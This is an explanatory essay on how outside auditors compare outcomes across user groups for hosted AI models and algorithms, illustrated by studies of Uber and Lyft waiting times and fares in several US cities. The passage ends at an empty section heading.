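# Auditing hosted AI models by comparing outcomes across user groups

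## What an outside auditor can see, and what counts as a disparity

An audit of an AI system is a systematic check of its behaviour against a standard, such as that a tool for sorting job applications should not favour men. Companies audit their own products and sometimes pay outsiders to do it. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, reserve the term "third-party auditor" for someone the audited company has not hired, such as a regulator, a journalist or a non-profit group. These auditors may work without the company's cooperation, or even its knowledge, in which case they can study little except what the product does when people use it.

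Outside auditors can still record what a service returns to different groups of users and compare the results. In *The Algorithms Beat*, a guide for journalists, Nicholas Diakopoulos gives an example from 2016, in which two researchers found longer Uber waits in the parts of Washington, D.C., where more people of colour live. This kind of check is an outcome comparison, a statistical audit that uses only outputs and compares groups' results without holding everything else about their requests fixed.

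### What a provider lets outsiders reach

A hosted model is an AI model that outsiders can use only through its provider's service. The provider keeps the weights (the learned numbers that determine the model's behaviour), the code and the training data. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses the term "closed-weight model" for much the same thing. People reach the model through a web page, an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. Some providers also publish the model itself. Stability AI, for example, offered its image generator Stable Diffusion both through a website and as a download that anyone with suitable hardware could run (*Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation*, 2023). According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), downloadable models support more robust research, but their misuse is harder to track.

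An outside auditor of a hosted model normally has black-box access, meaning they can only submit inputs and see outputs. Cen and Alur compare this to crash-testing a car; having the weights as well would be like being able to inspect every component. They regard black-box access as the minimum for a meaningful audit, while Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that a rigorous audit requires more.

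Logs of real requests and answers would be better material for comparing outcomes, because they record what people actually asked, but outsiders rarely get them. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) places the logs with the business that deploys a model. It treats an external regulator who arrives after an incident as having only inputs, outputs and visible behaviour, unless the company cooperates. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, are more hopeful about regulators, whom they expect to review documentation or logs, but they also put independent researchers, civil society groups and ordinary users at the black-box level. They observe that AI companies are becoming less open as they compete.

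Some auditors have asked users to share their own records of a service. Diakopoulos reports that the German organisation AlgorithmWatch collected almost 6 million Google search results from more than 4,000 people, who shared them through a browser plug-in. Donated records show what a service gives real users, but they also reflect all the differences between those users.

### Inputs and outputs

How much an auditor can infer depends on whether they can see an algorithm's inputs as well as its outputs. The Tow Center's *Algorithmic Accountability* (Diakopoulos, 2014) distinguishes two main cases in its chapter *Reverse Engineering*. In the first, an investigator can observe both inputs and outputs, as with an online API that accepts a request and returns a result. In the second, which the chapter describes as the one data journalists meet most often, only the outputs are visible. For example,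 news organisations obtained the scores from New York City's teacher rankings through a public-records request, but not the inputs behind them. Analysts could see that the scores were noisy, since a given teacher's results for different classes correlated at only 24 percent, but they could not see why. The chapter also allows for a middle condition, in which an investigator can observe some of the inputs but cannot control them.

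An auditor of a hosted chatbot types the question and reads the answer, but may not see the whole input. A company that deploys a chatbot can place a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, ahead of whatever the user types. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* lists system prompts among the things a black-box investigator lacks.

An API's output can also differ from what users see. Michael Keller, then a journalist at The Daily Beast, wanted to find out which sensitive words an iPhone would not correct when they were misspelled. According to the Tow Center study, Keller first queried the phone's API, then noticed that the phone corrected some of the words the API had seemed to ignore when a person typed them. Keller then scripted simulated iPhones to type like a human. An auditor who tests a model only through its API could likewise draw the wrong conclusions about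 the chat app.

Services also change while an auditor is testing them. Google changed its search algorithm 500 to 600 times a year, according to Diakopoulos. A careful auditor of a hosted model therefore reports the snapshot tested, meaning one fixed version of the model, rather than just the service name, which can refer to different versions over time.

### Disparity, disparate treatment, disparate impact

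A disparity is a measured difference in outcomes between groups, whatever its cause. ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reports that schools across the United States have been more likely to suspend or expel Black students. That is a disparity whether it is caused by the teachers, the rules or something else.

For a model that makes yes-or-no predictions, measuring a disparity can be a matter of subtraction. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, define a fairness gap as the distance between the model's average predictions for two groups:

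gap = | average of f(x) over group 1 − average of f(x) over group 0 |

Here f(x) is the model's prediction for input x. If a hiring tool recommends 60 percent of the men and 45 percent of the women, the gap is 15 percentage points. Each average is taken over the group's own inputs, which may differ between groups. If the men in the pool have more experience, the gap includes any effect of that difference on the recommendations. In experiments on small classifiers, Goyal and colleagues found that more data and computing power helped an auditor estimate this kind of gap more than deeper access to the model did.

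The size of a disparity also depends on which outcome the auditor compares, so the auditor has to name that outcome first. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants in the United States on their risk of reoffending. It compared scores from Broward County, Florida, with what the defendants did over the next two years. Black defendants were more likely to be labelled high-risk and then not be arrested again. The developer replied that the scores were equally accurate across races. Vadlamani and colleagues use the case to show that audits of the same data can reach conflicting conclusions when nobody has settled the criterion.

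Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of their group. The U.S. Supreme Court called it the "most easily understood type of discrimination" in *Teamsters v. United States* (1977). The record of that case includes the example of Feliberto Trujillo, a dockworker at a trucking company's Denver terminal who applied to become a long-distance driver. A personnel officer told him that he had one strike against him because he was a Chicano, and that as far as the officer knew, the company had no Chicano drivers.

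Disparate impact means worse outcomes for one group under a rule that does not mention the group. Duke Power, an electricity company, required workers at one of its plants to have a high-school diploma or pass intelligence tests before they could take certain jobs. According to FindLaw's summary of the Supreme Court's ruling in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the requirement was unrelated to job performance and disproportionately excluded Black workers. The legal doctrine also lets an employer defend such a rule by showing business necessity, which is not part of the term's plain meaning.

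In employment law, the U.S. Supreme Court treats proof of motive as critical to disparate treatment, though courts can sometimes infer motive from the differences in treatment themselves. It does not require proof of motive for disparate impact. US federal agencies have been moving away from disparate impact as a ground for enforcement, and ABC News reports that the Education Department dropped it from its rules on race and national origin in July 2026. The distinction is still useful for describing what a model does.

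The *Teamsters* case also shows how a simple count can serve as evidence of discrimination. Of the trucking company's 1,828 long-distance drivers, 8 were Black and 5 had Spanish surnames, although Black employees made up 5 percent of its total workforce and employees with Spanish surnames made up 4 percent. The company objected that statistics alone can never prove a pattern of discrimination. The Court replied that the government had not relied on them alone, because witnesses had described more than 40 specific incidents.

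An auditor of a hosted model has no human decision-maker to quote, and motive is hard to look for in software. To judge whether the model treated users differently "because of their group", the auditor can instead ask whether the answer would have been different if only the user's group had been different. A raw gap between groups does not settle that, because groups of real users nearly always differ in more than one way.

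### Comparing like with like

A confounder is a factor linked to both group membership and the outcome, and it can create or hide a disparity. ProPublica encountered one during the 2012 presidential election, when the Obama campaign was sending different versions of the same email to different people. ProPublica gathered thousands of these emails from recipients, who also completed a survey about their demographics, location, and whether they had donated or volunteered. In one instance, it concluded from this data that the campaign was targeting by age. After the election, its journalists learned that the campaign had used donation history, which was correlated with age. The Tow Center study uses this case to warn investigators who cannot see an algorithm's inputs that a correlation supports only a statistically informed guess about what the algorithm uses.

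ProPublica could ask its readers how old they were, but auditors often have no record of group membership and use a group proxy, a stand-in such as a name, a neighbourhood or a dialect. A proxy will put some people in the wrong group. It can also carry information besides the group. For example, a name meant to signal race may also suggest social class.

The usual remedy for a confounder is regression adjustment, which is comparing like with like by arithmetic. Suppose that older visitors to a library wait 8.5 minutes at the desk on average, and younger visitors 5.5. Everyone who comes at lunchtime waits 10 minutes and everyone who comes in the morning waits 4, but three-quarters of the older visitors come at lunchtime, against a quarter of the younger ones. Compare older and younger visitors who came at the same time of day, and the three-minute gap vanishes. A regression makes this comparison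 for many factors at once by fitting an equation to the data:

wait = a + b × older + c × lunchtime

"Older" and "lunchtime" each equal 1 for visitors who match the description and 0 for the rest. The fit gives a = 4, b = 0 and c = 6, so being older adds nothing to the wait once the equation includes the time of day. Without the time of day, b becomes 3.

Both equations summarise the data correctly, and they differ only in whether somebody recorded when each visitor came. Adjustment removes only the confounders that an auditor has thought of and measured. The Uber researchers adjusted for income, poverty and population density, but Diakopoulos still thought it difficult to attribute the longer waits to Uber's algorithm, because drivers' behaviour also affects waiting times.

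### Choosing a query and controlling an attribute

An auditor who cannot measure every confounder can instead try to rule them out through the design of the audit. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021) points out that audit studies in the social sciences are experiments, in which the researcher manipulates the variable of interest and then measures the outcome. Much of what is now called algorithmic auditing is observational, meaning that the auditor measures outcomes without manipulating anything. The two are easy to confuse when the auditor has only black-box access to a hosted model, because even an observational audit requires choosing which inputs to send.

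An auditor might test whether a ride service disadvantages Black neighbourhoods by asking it for the waiting time at fifty points on a map. Even if the points are well chosen, the auditor has not controlled the attribute under test, which is the racial make-up of the area. Moving from one point to another also changes the traffic and the supply of nearby drivers.

For example, Wall Street Journal reporters investigated online prices by visiting shopping sites through servers in different places, which let them choose their apparent location. Prices at the office-supply chain Staples varied with location, and the factor most strongly correlated with price was the distance to a rival's store, which explained about 90 percent of the pattern, according to the Tow Center study. The reporters might well have found a gap too if they had sorted the same prices by the race or income of local residents.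 Being able to choose locations would not have told them which local characteristic Staples was using.

To control the attribute, an auditor needs a controlled test input, which is a request built to differ from another only in the attribute under test. Social scientists have long used this method, mailing fictitious job applications that vary the signals of race or gender. With a language model, the auditor can make a single edit, such as changing the name at the end of a letter. If the answers differ systematically across many such pairs, the habits of real users cannot be the reason, because no real users were involved.

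The method has its own weaknesses. Vecchione and colleagues single out the difficulty of signalling the characteristic of interest without also signalling others, which is the same problem that names have. Invented letters may also not resemble the ones people write. The Tow Center study still rates experiments as more powerful than observation, but accepts that some inputs are individual people whom an investigator cannot simulate, or will not for ethical reasons.

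Diakopoulos advises journalists to concentrate on outcomes first, because identifying discrimination is often a more valuable initial step than explaining its cause. That is sensible for someone raising an alarm, but a provider who wants to fix the problem, or a court deciding who is responsible for it, will also need the explanation. Any outcome comparison of a hosted model should therefore be judged on whether it can detect a harmful disparity, meaning one that leaves a group worse off in something that matters. It should also be judged on which explanations it cannot rule out, whether or not it finds a gap.

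## The Uber waiting-time analysis in Washington, D.C.

The 2016 Uber study began as a question about prices, and race came into it only later. Uber raises its fares when demand for cars is high relative to supply, which it calls surge pricing, and it had argued that the higher fares bring more drivers onto the road. In 2015 Nicholas Diakopoulos reported that in Washington they seemed instead to move working drivers from one neighbourhood to another. If so, some places were getting quicker cars at the expense of others. Jennifer Stark, a former neuroscientist who had joined Diakopoulos's lab, worked with Diakopoulos to find out which places gained and who lived there. Their findings appeared in The Washington Post's *Uber seems to offer better service in areas with more white people* (2016), and Stark described the work behind them in OpenNews' *How I Investigated Uber Surge Pricing in D.C.*

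### Collecting the waiting times

Uber's public API returned the current surge multiplier and the estimated wait for each type of car at any latitude and longitude, without anyone ordering a ride. Stark wanted to query at least one point in every census tract, the neighbourhood-sized area for which the US Census Bureau publishes statistics. Washington's tracts range from about 0.08 to 2.5 square miles, so a coarse grid would miss the small ones.

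Stark laid a 22-by-22 grid over the city and wrote code to drop any point that was outside the District or had no street address, since few people request rides from places like rivers or cemeteries. Stark then added the centre points of tracts that the grid had missed. Seven of these had no valid address, so Stark moved them by hand to the nearest one. The final set had 276 locations.

From February 3 to March 2, 2016, a program queried all 276 locations every three minutes, often enough to catch the briefest surges in Washington that Stark and Diakopoulos knew of. That makes about 13,400 rounds, or 3.7 million readings for each type of car if every query succeeded. They kept only the readings for uberX, the most common type, because some of Uber's other products had very different surge patterns. They then averaged the readings within each tract and calculated the share of time that surge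 pricing was in effect there.

The researchers took data on residents' income, poverty and race from the Census Bureau's 2014 American Community Survey. Their statistical model needed race as two categories, so on advice from demographers they counted Hispanic white residents as white and grouped Black, Asian, Hispanic Black and Hispanic Asian residents as people of colour. The analysis therefore can't distinguish a mostly Black census tract from a mostly Asian one.

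### The waits and the regression

Waits were generally longer towards the edges of the city than in the centre. In Congress Heights, Bellevue and Washington Highlands, which the article named among the tracts most affected, the average wait was almost seven minutes. In Dupont Circle, Logan Circle and Georgetown, which are majority white, it was just over four.

To compare like with like, Stark and Diakopoulos fitted a regression. Leaving out the constant, and rounding, it was:

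wait = 0.48 × colour − 0.17 × income − 0.40 × density − 0.21 × poverty − 0.13 × (colour × income) + 0.31 × (colour × poverty)

"Colour" is the share of residents who are people of colour. Every quantity is given in standard deviations from the average tract, so that percentages, dollars and seconds are on one scale. A standard deviation measures how widely tracts are spread around their average.

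The 0.48 is measured in standard deviations, not percent. For two tracts with average income, average poverty and the same population density, the model predicts that the average wait will be 0.48 standard deviations longer in the tract where the share of people of colour is one standard deviation higher. If the standard deviation of tract waits were 60 seconds, for example, the difference would be about 29 seconds.

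The last two terms let the association with race vary with a tract's income and poverty, so 0.48 applies only when both are average. In a tract with income one standard deviation below average and poverty one standard deviation above, the figure rises to 0.48 + 0.13 + 0.31 = 0.92. In a tract one standard deviation better off on both measures, it falls to 0.04. The article said that, between tracts with the same income, poverty and density, the one with more people of colour would have longer waits. Taken at face value, the coefficients support that claim for poor and average tracts, but barely for well-off ones.

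Stark and Diakopoulos did not initially include population density in their model. They added it only because an Uber engineer asked about it when they phoned the company for comment before publication. According to OpenNews, Diakopoulos kept the company on the line while Stark calculated each tract's density from its population and land area and reran the model. The association with race remained, but density had the second-largest coefficient in the model.

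Stark and Diakopoulos ran the same kind of regression on the share of time that a tract spent surging, and the coefficient for people of colour was −0.57. Tracts with more people of colour surged less, which fits the idea that surges draw drivers elsewhere. Riders in whiter tracts got cars sooner but faced raised fares more often. In Dupont Circle, Logan Circle and Georgetown, surge pricing was in effect 43 percent of the time. Stark and Diakopoulos defined better service as a shorter wait. Someone who cared more about price than about three minutes of waiting could have found a disparity in the opposite direction in the same records.

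### The bug and the second dataset

Stark and Diakopoulos published their code and raw data, and a user of the code later reported a bug in the script that gathered the readings. They fixed the bug in October 2016 and collected a new dataset. *Correction to "Uber seems to offer better service in areas with more white people"* lists every affected statement.

Many of the numbers changed a good deal. The original article had tracts surging between 16 and 47 percent of the time, and the new range was 2 to 32 percent. The figure for Dupont Circle and its neighbours fell from 43 percent to 27. Average waits there dropped from just over four minutes to just over three, while in the worst-served tracts they went from almost seven minutes to just over six and a half. The gap between the two sets of tracts therefore grew. The regression coefficients kept their signs:

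| Predictor | Wait, first data | Wait, new data | Time surging, first data | Time surging, new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people of colour | 0.48 | 0.53 | −0.57 | −0.62 |
| Median household income | −0.17 | −0.19 | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| Population density | −0.40 | −0.29 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Poverty | −0.21 | −0.16 | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| People of colour × income | −0.13 | −0.27 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| People of colour × poverty | 0.31 | 0.21 | −0.15 | −0.25 |

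Stark and Diakopoulos concluded that the bug had added noise to the data rather than created a false correlation, because the results were more statistically significant without it. They may be right, but they had changed other things too. The new readings came from late 2016 rather than February, and they switched from a generalised linear model to a robust one, which gives less weight to outlying tracts. It is therefore unclear how much of the change from 0.48 to 0.53 came from the fix. The second dataset does show that the pattern wasn't limited to one month or one version of the script.

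The episode is a good argument for publishing the data-collection code along with the data. The fault was in the collection script, so anyone who reran the analysis on the published readings would have got the same wrong numbers. Stark says someone published a further analysis of the first dataset within a week of its release, and that analysis would have had the same fault. Auditors can't always publish their data, however. In *Peeking Beneath the Hood of Uber*, Chen, Mislove and Wilson (2015) studied the service in San Francisco and Manhattan, but Uber's terms of service kept them from releasing what they collected.

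### Explanations the data left open

The API returned a waiting time and a price multiplier. It did not return the number of people who wanted a car or the number of drivers nearby, so Stark and Diakopoulos could not separate demand from supply.

Low demand could produce the whole pattern. If few people in a neighbourhood ask for cars, prices seldom surge, drivers have little reason to go there, and the occasional rider waits a long time. Stark thought that surges began once enough people in an area had opened the app. Chen and colleagues had earlier found some evidence against that. In places where they expected no surge, they ran 43 simulated copies of the app at the same spot for an hour, and the surge multiplier never changed.

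Their method came closer to measuring supply and demand. The passenger app displays the eight nearest cars, so by spreading the 43 copies over a small area they could count cars and treat each one that vanished as a possible booking. They tested this on a replay of New York taxi records, where it detected 97 percent of the taxis and 95 percent of the disappearances. But the method can't distinguish a driver who logs off from one who picks someone up, and it misses people who want a car and can't get one. Stark and Diakopoulos hoped to estimate demand from taxi records instead, and Stark filed a public-records request for them.

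Drivers' choices could also produce the disparity. In online forums, Uber drivers described avoiding areas that weren't surging, and some admitted to going offline to avoid requests from particular places. What the disparity means depends on their reasons, but the API would return the same long wait whether drivers avoided a neighbourhood because fares are scarce, because of its crime rate, or because of who lives there. Stark wanted to look at crime rates next, since drivers' sense of risk might affect where they switch off the app.

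Universities, bars and restaurants also attract riders, and many of the white tracts with short waits had them. Edgewood had them too, and its residents were 75 percent people of colour, but its average wait in the new data was 246 seconds, against an average of 275. The regression could adjust for how many people live in a tract, but not for how many go there to study or drink. Washingtonian, which mapped the pair's data by hour, found that fares surged at about 2 a.m. on Sundays in Logan Circle and Shaw, as the bars emptied.

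Limited access to bank accounts may also explain some of the low demand for Uber in areas with long waits. Uber relied on electronic payment, and Stark cited a 2013 estimate that 14.5 percent of Washington's residents had no bank account. If many of them lived in those areas, demand there was low partly because they could not have used the service, however good it was.

Long waits can also reduce demand, because people who see them may stop opening the app, which gives drivers even less reason to come. An auditor who obtained demand figures and adjusted for them would therefore remove from the measured disparity any part that arose because long waits had driven customers away.

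### Projected waits and whole tracts

The Washington analysis used Uber's own estimates of waiting times. Nobody ordered a car, so the data can't show whether cars arrived on time or drivers cancelled. If Uber's estimates were less accurate in some neighbourhoods than in others, the real gap in waiting times could be larger or smaller than the one Stark and Diakopoulos reported.

In April 2015, Chen and colleagues also noticed that app users sometimes got surge multipliers from the previous five minutes, while the API returned the current ones. About 90 percent of these episodes affected only one of their 43 simulated users at a time. Uber's engineers traced them to a bug.

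The study compared tracts, and its queries included a location but not a rider's race, so white and Black residents of the same street shared one data point. It could find a disparity between places, but it could not show whether Uber or its drivers would treat two people at the same corner differently, which would take tests with real riders. Stark and Diakopoulos called a racially biased agenda at Uber extremely unlikely, and asked whether the company should still have to address an unintended disparity. In legal terms, they had evidence that pointed towards disparate impact but none of disparate treatment. Uber replied that city dynamics are complicated and need more research.

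### A different answer in Seattle

In the summer of 2015, half a year before the Washington readings, Hughes and MacKenzie collected the same kind of data around Seattle, gathering nearly a million estimated uberX waits over two months. *Transportation network company wait times in Greater Seattle* (2016) compared the waits across census block groups, which are subdivisions of tracts, and adjusted for population density and employment density (how many people work in an area).

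Uber waits were longer in richer neighbourhoods. According to the University of Washington, whose engineers did the analysis, each extra $10,000 of average income went with a 2.3 percent longer wait, or about 7 seconds on a five-minute wait. If the percentages compound, waits in a neighbourhood with average income $50,000 higher would be about 12 percent longer, or 36 seconds on the same five-minute wait. The share of minority residents made almost no difference on average. MacKenzie said the team had not expected the income result at all, and called it good news.

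Both studies can be right, partly because Seattle's main finding is about income and Washington's is about race. Their income results do conflict, since higher income went with longer waits in Seattle and shorter waits in the Washington model. But the Washington model also included poverty, and higher poverty went with shorter waits too. Income and poverty usually move in opposite directions, so a regression has trouble separating their effects, and neither coefficient means much by itself.

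The difference on race is harder to explain. One possible reason is that Hughes and MacKenzie adjusted for where people work and Stark and Diakopoulos didn't. Areas with more offices have more riders, which attracts more drivers. If Washington's whiter tracts also have more jobs, part of the 0.48 association is due to jobs. Because the Washington data are public, someone could add employment figures to the model and see how much of the association remains.

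The Seattle model also accounted for the similarity between neighbouring areas, whereas Stark and Diakopoulos's models treated each tract as independent. If ten adjacent tracts have long waits because they are all far from the centre, they are closer to one observation than to ten, and counting them as ten makes the findings look more certain than they are.

The cities may also differ. When Hughes and MacKenzie let the relationships vary by location, the strength of the associations changed across the Seattle region, and some changed direction. If that can happen within one region, there's no reason to expect Washington and Seattle to match. Stark had already written that a different result in Warwick, Rhode Island, would not make the Washington finding less true.

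The near-zero average for race in Seattle also concealed a disparity. Neighbourhoods with more minority residents had longer waits late at night and shorter ones during the day, and these differences roughly cancelled out. An auditor who looked only at the average would have reported no disparity. Stark and Diakopoulos's tract averages combine day and night too, so the disparity in Washington could have been much worse at some hours than at others.

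### Fares in Chicago

The Washington and Seattle studies used quotes for rides that nobody took. Chicago, however, requires ride-hailing companies to report actual trips and publishes anonymised records of them. In *Disparate Impact of Artificial Intelligence Bias in Ridehailing Economy's Price Discrimination Algorithms*, Pandey and Caliskan (2020) used these records to compare fares across neighbourhoods.

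Pandey and Caliskan began with 100.7 million Chicago trips between November 2018 and September 2019. After dropping shared rides and incomplete records, they had about 68 million. Each record included the fare, the duration, and the census tracts where the trip began and ended. To protect privacy, the city rounded fares to the nearest $2.50 and times to the nearest 15 minutes, and it published nothing about the riders. The records also didn't name the company, though Uber had about 72 percent of the Chicago market. Pandey and Caliskan calculated an average fare per mile for each of 1,159 tracts and, like Stark and Diakopoulos, took the demographics from the American Community Survey.

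Instead of fitting a regression, they split the tracts in two at some threshold, such as 20 percent non-white residents, and computed Cohen's d, a standard measure of the size of a difference:

d = (average fare per mile below the threshold − average above it) / standard deviation of fares per mile

They repeated this for thresholds across the whole scale and combined the results into one weighted average per attribute. A negative d means tracts with more of the attribute had higher fares. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

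Fares per mile were higher in poorer and less white neighbourhoods, by a fairly small margin. For the share of non-white residents, d was −0.32 for trips ending in a tract and −0.22 for trips beginning there. For poverty, it was −0.28 and −0.19. The figures for the share of residents over 40 were more than twice as large, at 0.69 and 0.66, with higher fares in younger neighbourhoods. Fares averaged about $3.00 a mile in tracts where less than a fifth of residents were over 40, and about $2.50 elsewhere.

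Some of these results depend on the survey's demographic figures, which have margins of error. Pandey and Caliskan recalculated everything at both ends of those margins. The racial difference for drop-offs remained, at between −0.29 and −0.35. For pick-ups, it shrank to −0.13 at the lower end and was no longer statistically significant. The poverty result for pick-ups lost significance at both ends.

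Pandey and Caliskan looked at one attribute at a time, which is a bigger worry than size. Stark and Diakopoulos at least adjusted for income, poverty and density. If Chicago's less white neighbourhoods are also younger, age could account for some of the −0.32. Having 68 million trips doesn't solve this, because more data only makes the estimate of the same mixed effect more precise.

Fare per mile is also hard to interpret because it depends on trip length and traffic. Uber's fares typically include a base charge as well as charges for distance and time. With a $2 base charge and $1 a mile, for example, a two-mile trip costs $2.00 a mile and a ten-mile trip costs $1.20. Neighbourhoods where people take short trips will therefore look expensive even if everyone pays the same rates. Slow traffic also raises the fare per mile because riders pay for time, and trips ending in less white neighbourhoods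 took longer per mile (d = −0.31). Pandey and Caliskan accept that trip duration may explain the higher fares there.

Pandey and Caliskan argue that demand can't explain the higher fares in poorer and less white neighbourhoods, because these had fewer trips per square metre, and low demand should make fares lower. But the records list only completed trips. A neighbourhood where many people request a car and few get one would also have few trips, and its fares would rise. The records also leave out people who saw the fare and took the bus instead. Pandey and Caliskan discuss the possibility that drivers avoid some areas, through prejudice or fear of crime, and that the pricing software raises fares in response to the resulting shortage. They couldn't test this because they had no data on where drivers were.

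Pandey and Caliskan ran the same analysis on about 10 million Chicago taxi rides from the same months, after removing records with implausible fares, including one of about $90,000 a mile. Taxi fares per mile had no significant association with the racial makeup or poverty of the pickup or drop-off neighbourhood. This makes it somewhat more likely that something about ride-hailing itself is involved. The evidence is far from conclusive, because the taxi data covered only 820 tracts and taxi passengers may make different kinds of trips.

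Both companies objected to the study in New Scientist's article about it, *Uber and Lyft pricing algorithms charge more in non-white areas* (Lu, 2020). Lyft said that the analysis seemed to ignore factors such as the time of day and the purpose of trips. Uber also cited land use and warned against equating correlation with causation. The objection about time is fair, because Pandey and Caliskan's tract averages combine rides from all hours. They could have compared rides at the same hour, since the records include the time of each trip. The records do not include trip purposes. The companies also had detailed, nonpublic information about requests and about how they steered drivers around the city.

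## Matched testers and simultaneous requests

The Washington, Seattle and Chicago studies compared neighbourhoods. To find out whether drivers treat individual riders differently, researchers send testers who request the same service in the same way and differ, as far as possible, only in the attribute being tested. Because the researchers control who asks, where and when, they can rule out confounders that the neighbourhood studies could at best adjust for.

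### Two names for one passenger

Ge, Knittel and colleagues (2021), in *Racial discrimination in transportation network companies*, sent passengers on nearly 1,000 Uber and Lyft rides in Boston along routes the researchers controlled. The passengers chose at random between an account with an African American-sounding name and one with a white-sounding name. Because the same people travelled under both kinds of name, their clothes and manners could not explain a difference in outcomes between the two.

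Uber and Lyft showed drivers the passenger's name at different times. *Ridehail Revolution* (Brown, 2018) reports that Uber drivers saw only the passenger's star rating and distance before accepting a request and learned the name afterwards, while Lyft drivers saw the name and a photo before accepting. A driver who wanted to avoid Black passengers would therefore have to accept and then cancel on Uber, but could ignore the request on Lyft.

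The Boston cancellations fit that account. Drivers cancelled 10 percent of requests under African American-sounding names and 5 percent under white-sounding ones, according to Brown's summary of the team's first paper, from 2016. The difference arose on Uber, while the name had no effect on cancellations on Lyft. This suggests that the difference came from Uber drivers' choices after accepting a request, rather than from the software that matched them with passengers.

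The Lyft result doesn't show that Lyft drivers were fairer, because ignoring a request doesn't produce a cancellation. It only makes the search for another driver slightly longer.

Ge and colleagues also found that the extra cancellations on Uber did not make waits measurably longer. If each cancellation delays a passenger by three minutes, for example, five more per hundred requests add only nine seconds to the average wait. An auditor who recorded only waiting times, as in Washington, would have missed the disparity.

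In Seattle the team compared Black and white riders on Uber, Lyft and a taxi app called Flywheel, and found evidence of discrimination against Black riders in Uber's waiting times. Brown questions how well the design separated the effect of the rider's race from the effect of the location. The 208 Uber trips began at about 57 locations, an average of fewer than four trips each, and eight research assistants made the requests. If some of them went more often to places with slow service, a difference between places would look like a difference between riders. The team used census data to adjust for neighbourhood characteristics, but the census doesn't record poor street lighting or a neighbourhood's bad reputation.

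### Eighteen riders at two locations

Brown's own audit, in Los Angeles, used two pick-up points about two miles apart. One was in downtown Culver City, where most residents are white. The other was on the border between a mostly Black neighbourhood and a mostly Hispanic one, where the median household income was about half as high. Eighteen students from the University of California, Los Angeles, requested rides between 9 a.m. and 9 p.m. for nine weeks in late 2017.

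The students were all between 20 and 30, had ratings of at least 4.5 stars, and wore plain clothes. They uploaded new profile photos to Lyft, each with a white background. They used their own names because Uber and Lyft prohibit impersonation. Of their 1,704 requests, 1,270 were for Uber or Lyft, and 434 were phone calls to taxi companies for comparison.

The table combines Brown's figures with the average gaps from *The Equalizer*, Brown's summary of the research in Transfers Magazine. The extra wait is how much longer Black riders waited than white riders, after adjustment for rush hour and, for taxis, the company. The brackets show a 95 percent confidence interval, which indicates how far chance could have moved the estimate.

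| Service | Requests | Average wait | Extra wait for Black riders | Cancelled, Black riders | Cancelled, white riders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyft | 646 | 5.5 min | 1 min 4 s (32 s to 1 min 43 s) | 7% | 3% |
| Uber | 624 | 6.1 min | 52 s (11 s to 1 min 30 s) | 6% | 2% |
| Taxi | 434 | 24.3 min | 10 min 30 s (6 min 14 s to 14 min 47 s) | 26% | 14% |

A cancellation was usually worse for the rider with a taxi than with Uber or Lyft. Uber and Lyft found another driver 18 seconds later on average, and all but four of the requests ended in a ride. Nearly a fifth of the taxi requests ended without one, mostly because no taxi came. Two taxi drivers demanded cash up front or refused a card, and in both cases the rider was a Black man.

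The cancellation gaps on Uber and Lyft are based on small numbers. The Uber percentages correspond to about ten cancellations in 172 requests by Black riders and five in 241 by white riders. After adjustment, the gap was about four percentage points on both services, but it was statistically significant only on Uber. The Lyft estimate was less certain, which does not show that Lyft had no gap.

Brown also tried to find at what point drivers discriminated. If Lyft drivers were passing over Black riders, those riders should wait longer for the app to assign a driver, and they did, by 7 seconds. But they also waited 4 seconds longer on Uber, where drivers couldn't yet know their race. Whatever caused the Uber delay may also have caused much of the Lyft delay. One possible cause is star ratings, which Uber drivers did see.

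Most of the extra wait came after a driver was assigned. Uber drivers then took an average of 5.8 minutes to reach a Black rider and 5.2 to reach a white one. On Lyft the figures were 5.4 and 4.3. A reluctant driver can dawdle, and on Lyft the nearest driver may have declined, leaving the trip to one farther away. But up to three students worked independently at any one time, rather than requesting rides in pairs at the same minute, and the adjustment for rush hour was rough. If the Black students happened to work more shifts when cars were scarce, scheduling would explain some of the gap. Scheduling is a less convincing explanation for the ten-minute gap with taxis.

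The audit also changed the taxi service it was measuring. The same few taxi drivers kept getting calls for the same trip, and some began to wait nearby for the next one. The share of taxis that failed to show up within an hour fell from 15 percent in October to about 6 percent in December. Brown therefore treats the taxi waits and cancellation rates as low estimates.

### A fair corner in an underserved district

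Brown chose fixed locations so that a driver's view of a neighbourhood could not affect the comparison. A driver who avoids an area for fear of crime should turn down everyone there, whatever their race, and so add nothing to the measured gap between Black and white riders.

For the same reason, a matched test at one corner can't reveal that a whole district is underserved. Suppose that everyone in district A waits 4 minutes for a car and everyone in district B waits 12. Matched testers will find no gap in either district. But if 80 percent of the city's Black riders live in B and 80 percent of its white riders live in A, Black riders wait 10.4 minutes on average and white riders wait 5.6.

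Matched testers can also find a disparity that the Washington study would miss, because its queries gave only a location. If drivers everywhere make Black passengers wait two minutes longer, testers can find the gap at any corner, but location queries can't. The two methods therefore don't contradict each other when only one finds a disparity. The remedies would differ as well, with more cars needed to close a gap between locations and a change in drivers' behaviour needed to close a gap between passengers.

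Brown found no significant difference in Uber and Lyft wait times or cancellations between the two Los Angeles sites, but two sites can't represent a county. To study neighbourhoods, Brown obtained records of every Lyft trip to, from and within Los Angeles County over three months in 2016, more than 6.3 million in all. The trips reached census tracts home to 99.8 percent of the population. After adjusting for other neighbourhood characteristics, Brown found no evidence of less service in poor or mostly Black areas.

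That is reassuring about whether Lyft's drivers went to those places, but less so about how well they served riders there. Like the Chicago fare records, these records cover only completed trips, and a neighbourhood with few household cars may produce many trips even if each rider waits a long time. Riders from mostly Asian and mostly Hispanic neighbourhoods took fewer trips, which could reflect carpooling, a lack of bank accounts or smartphones, or something else.

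### The same groceries at the same time

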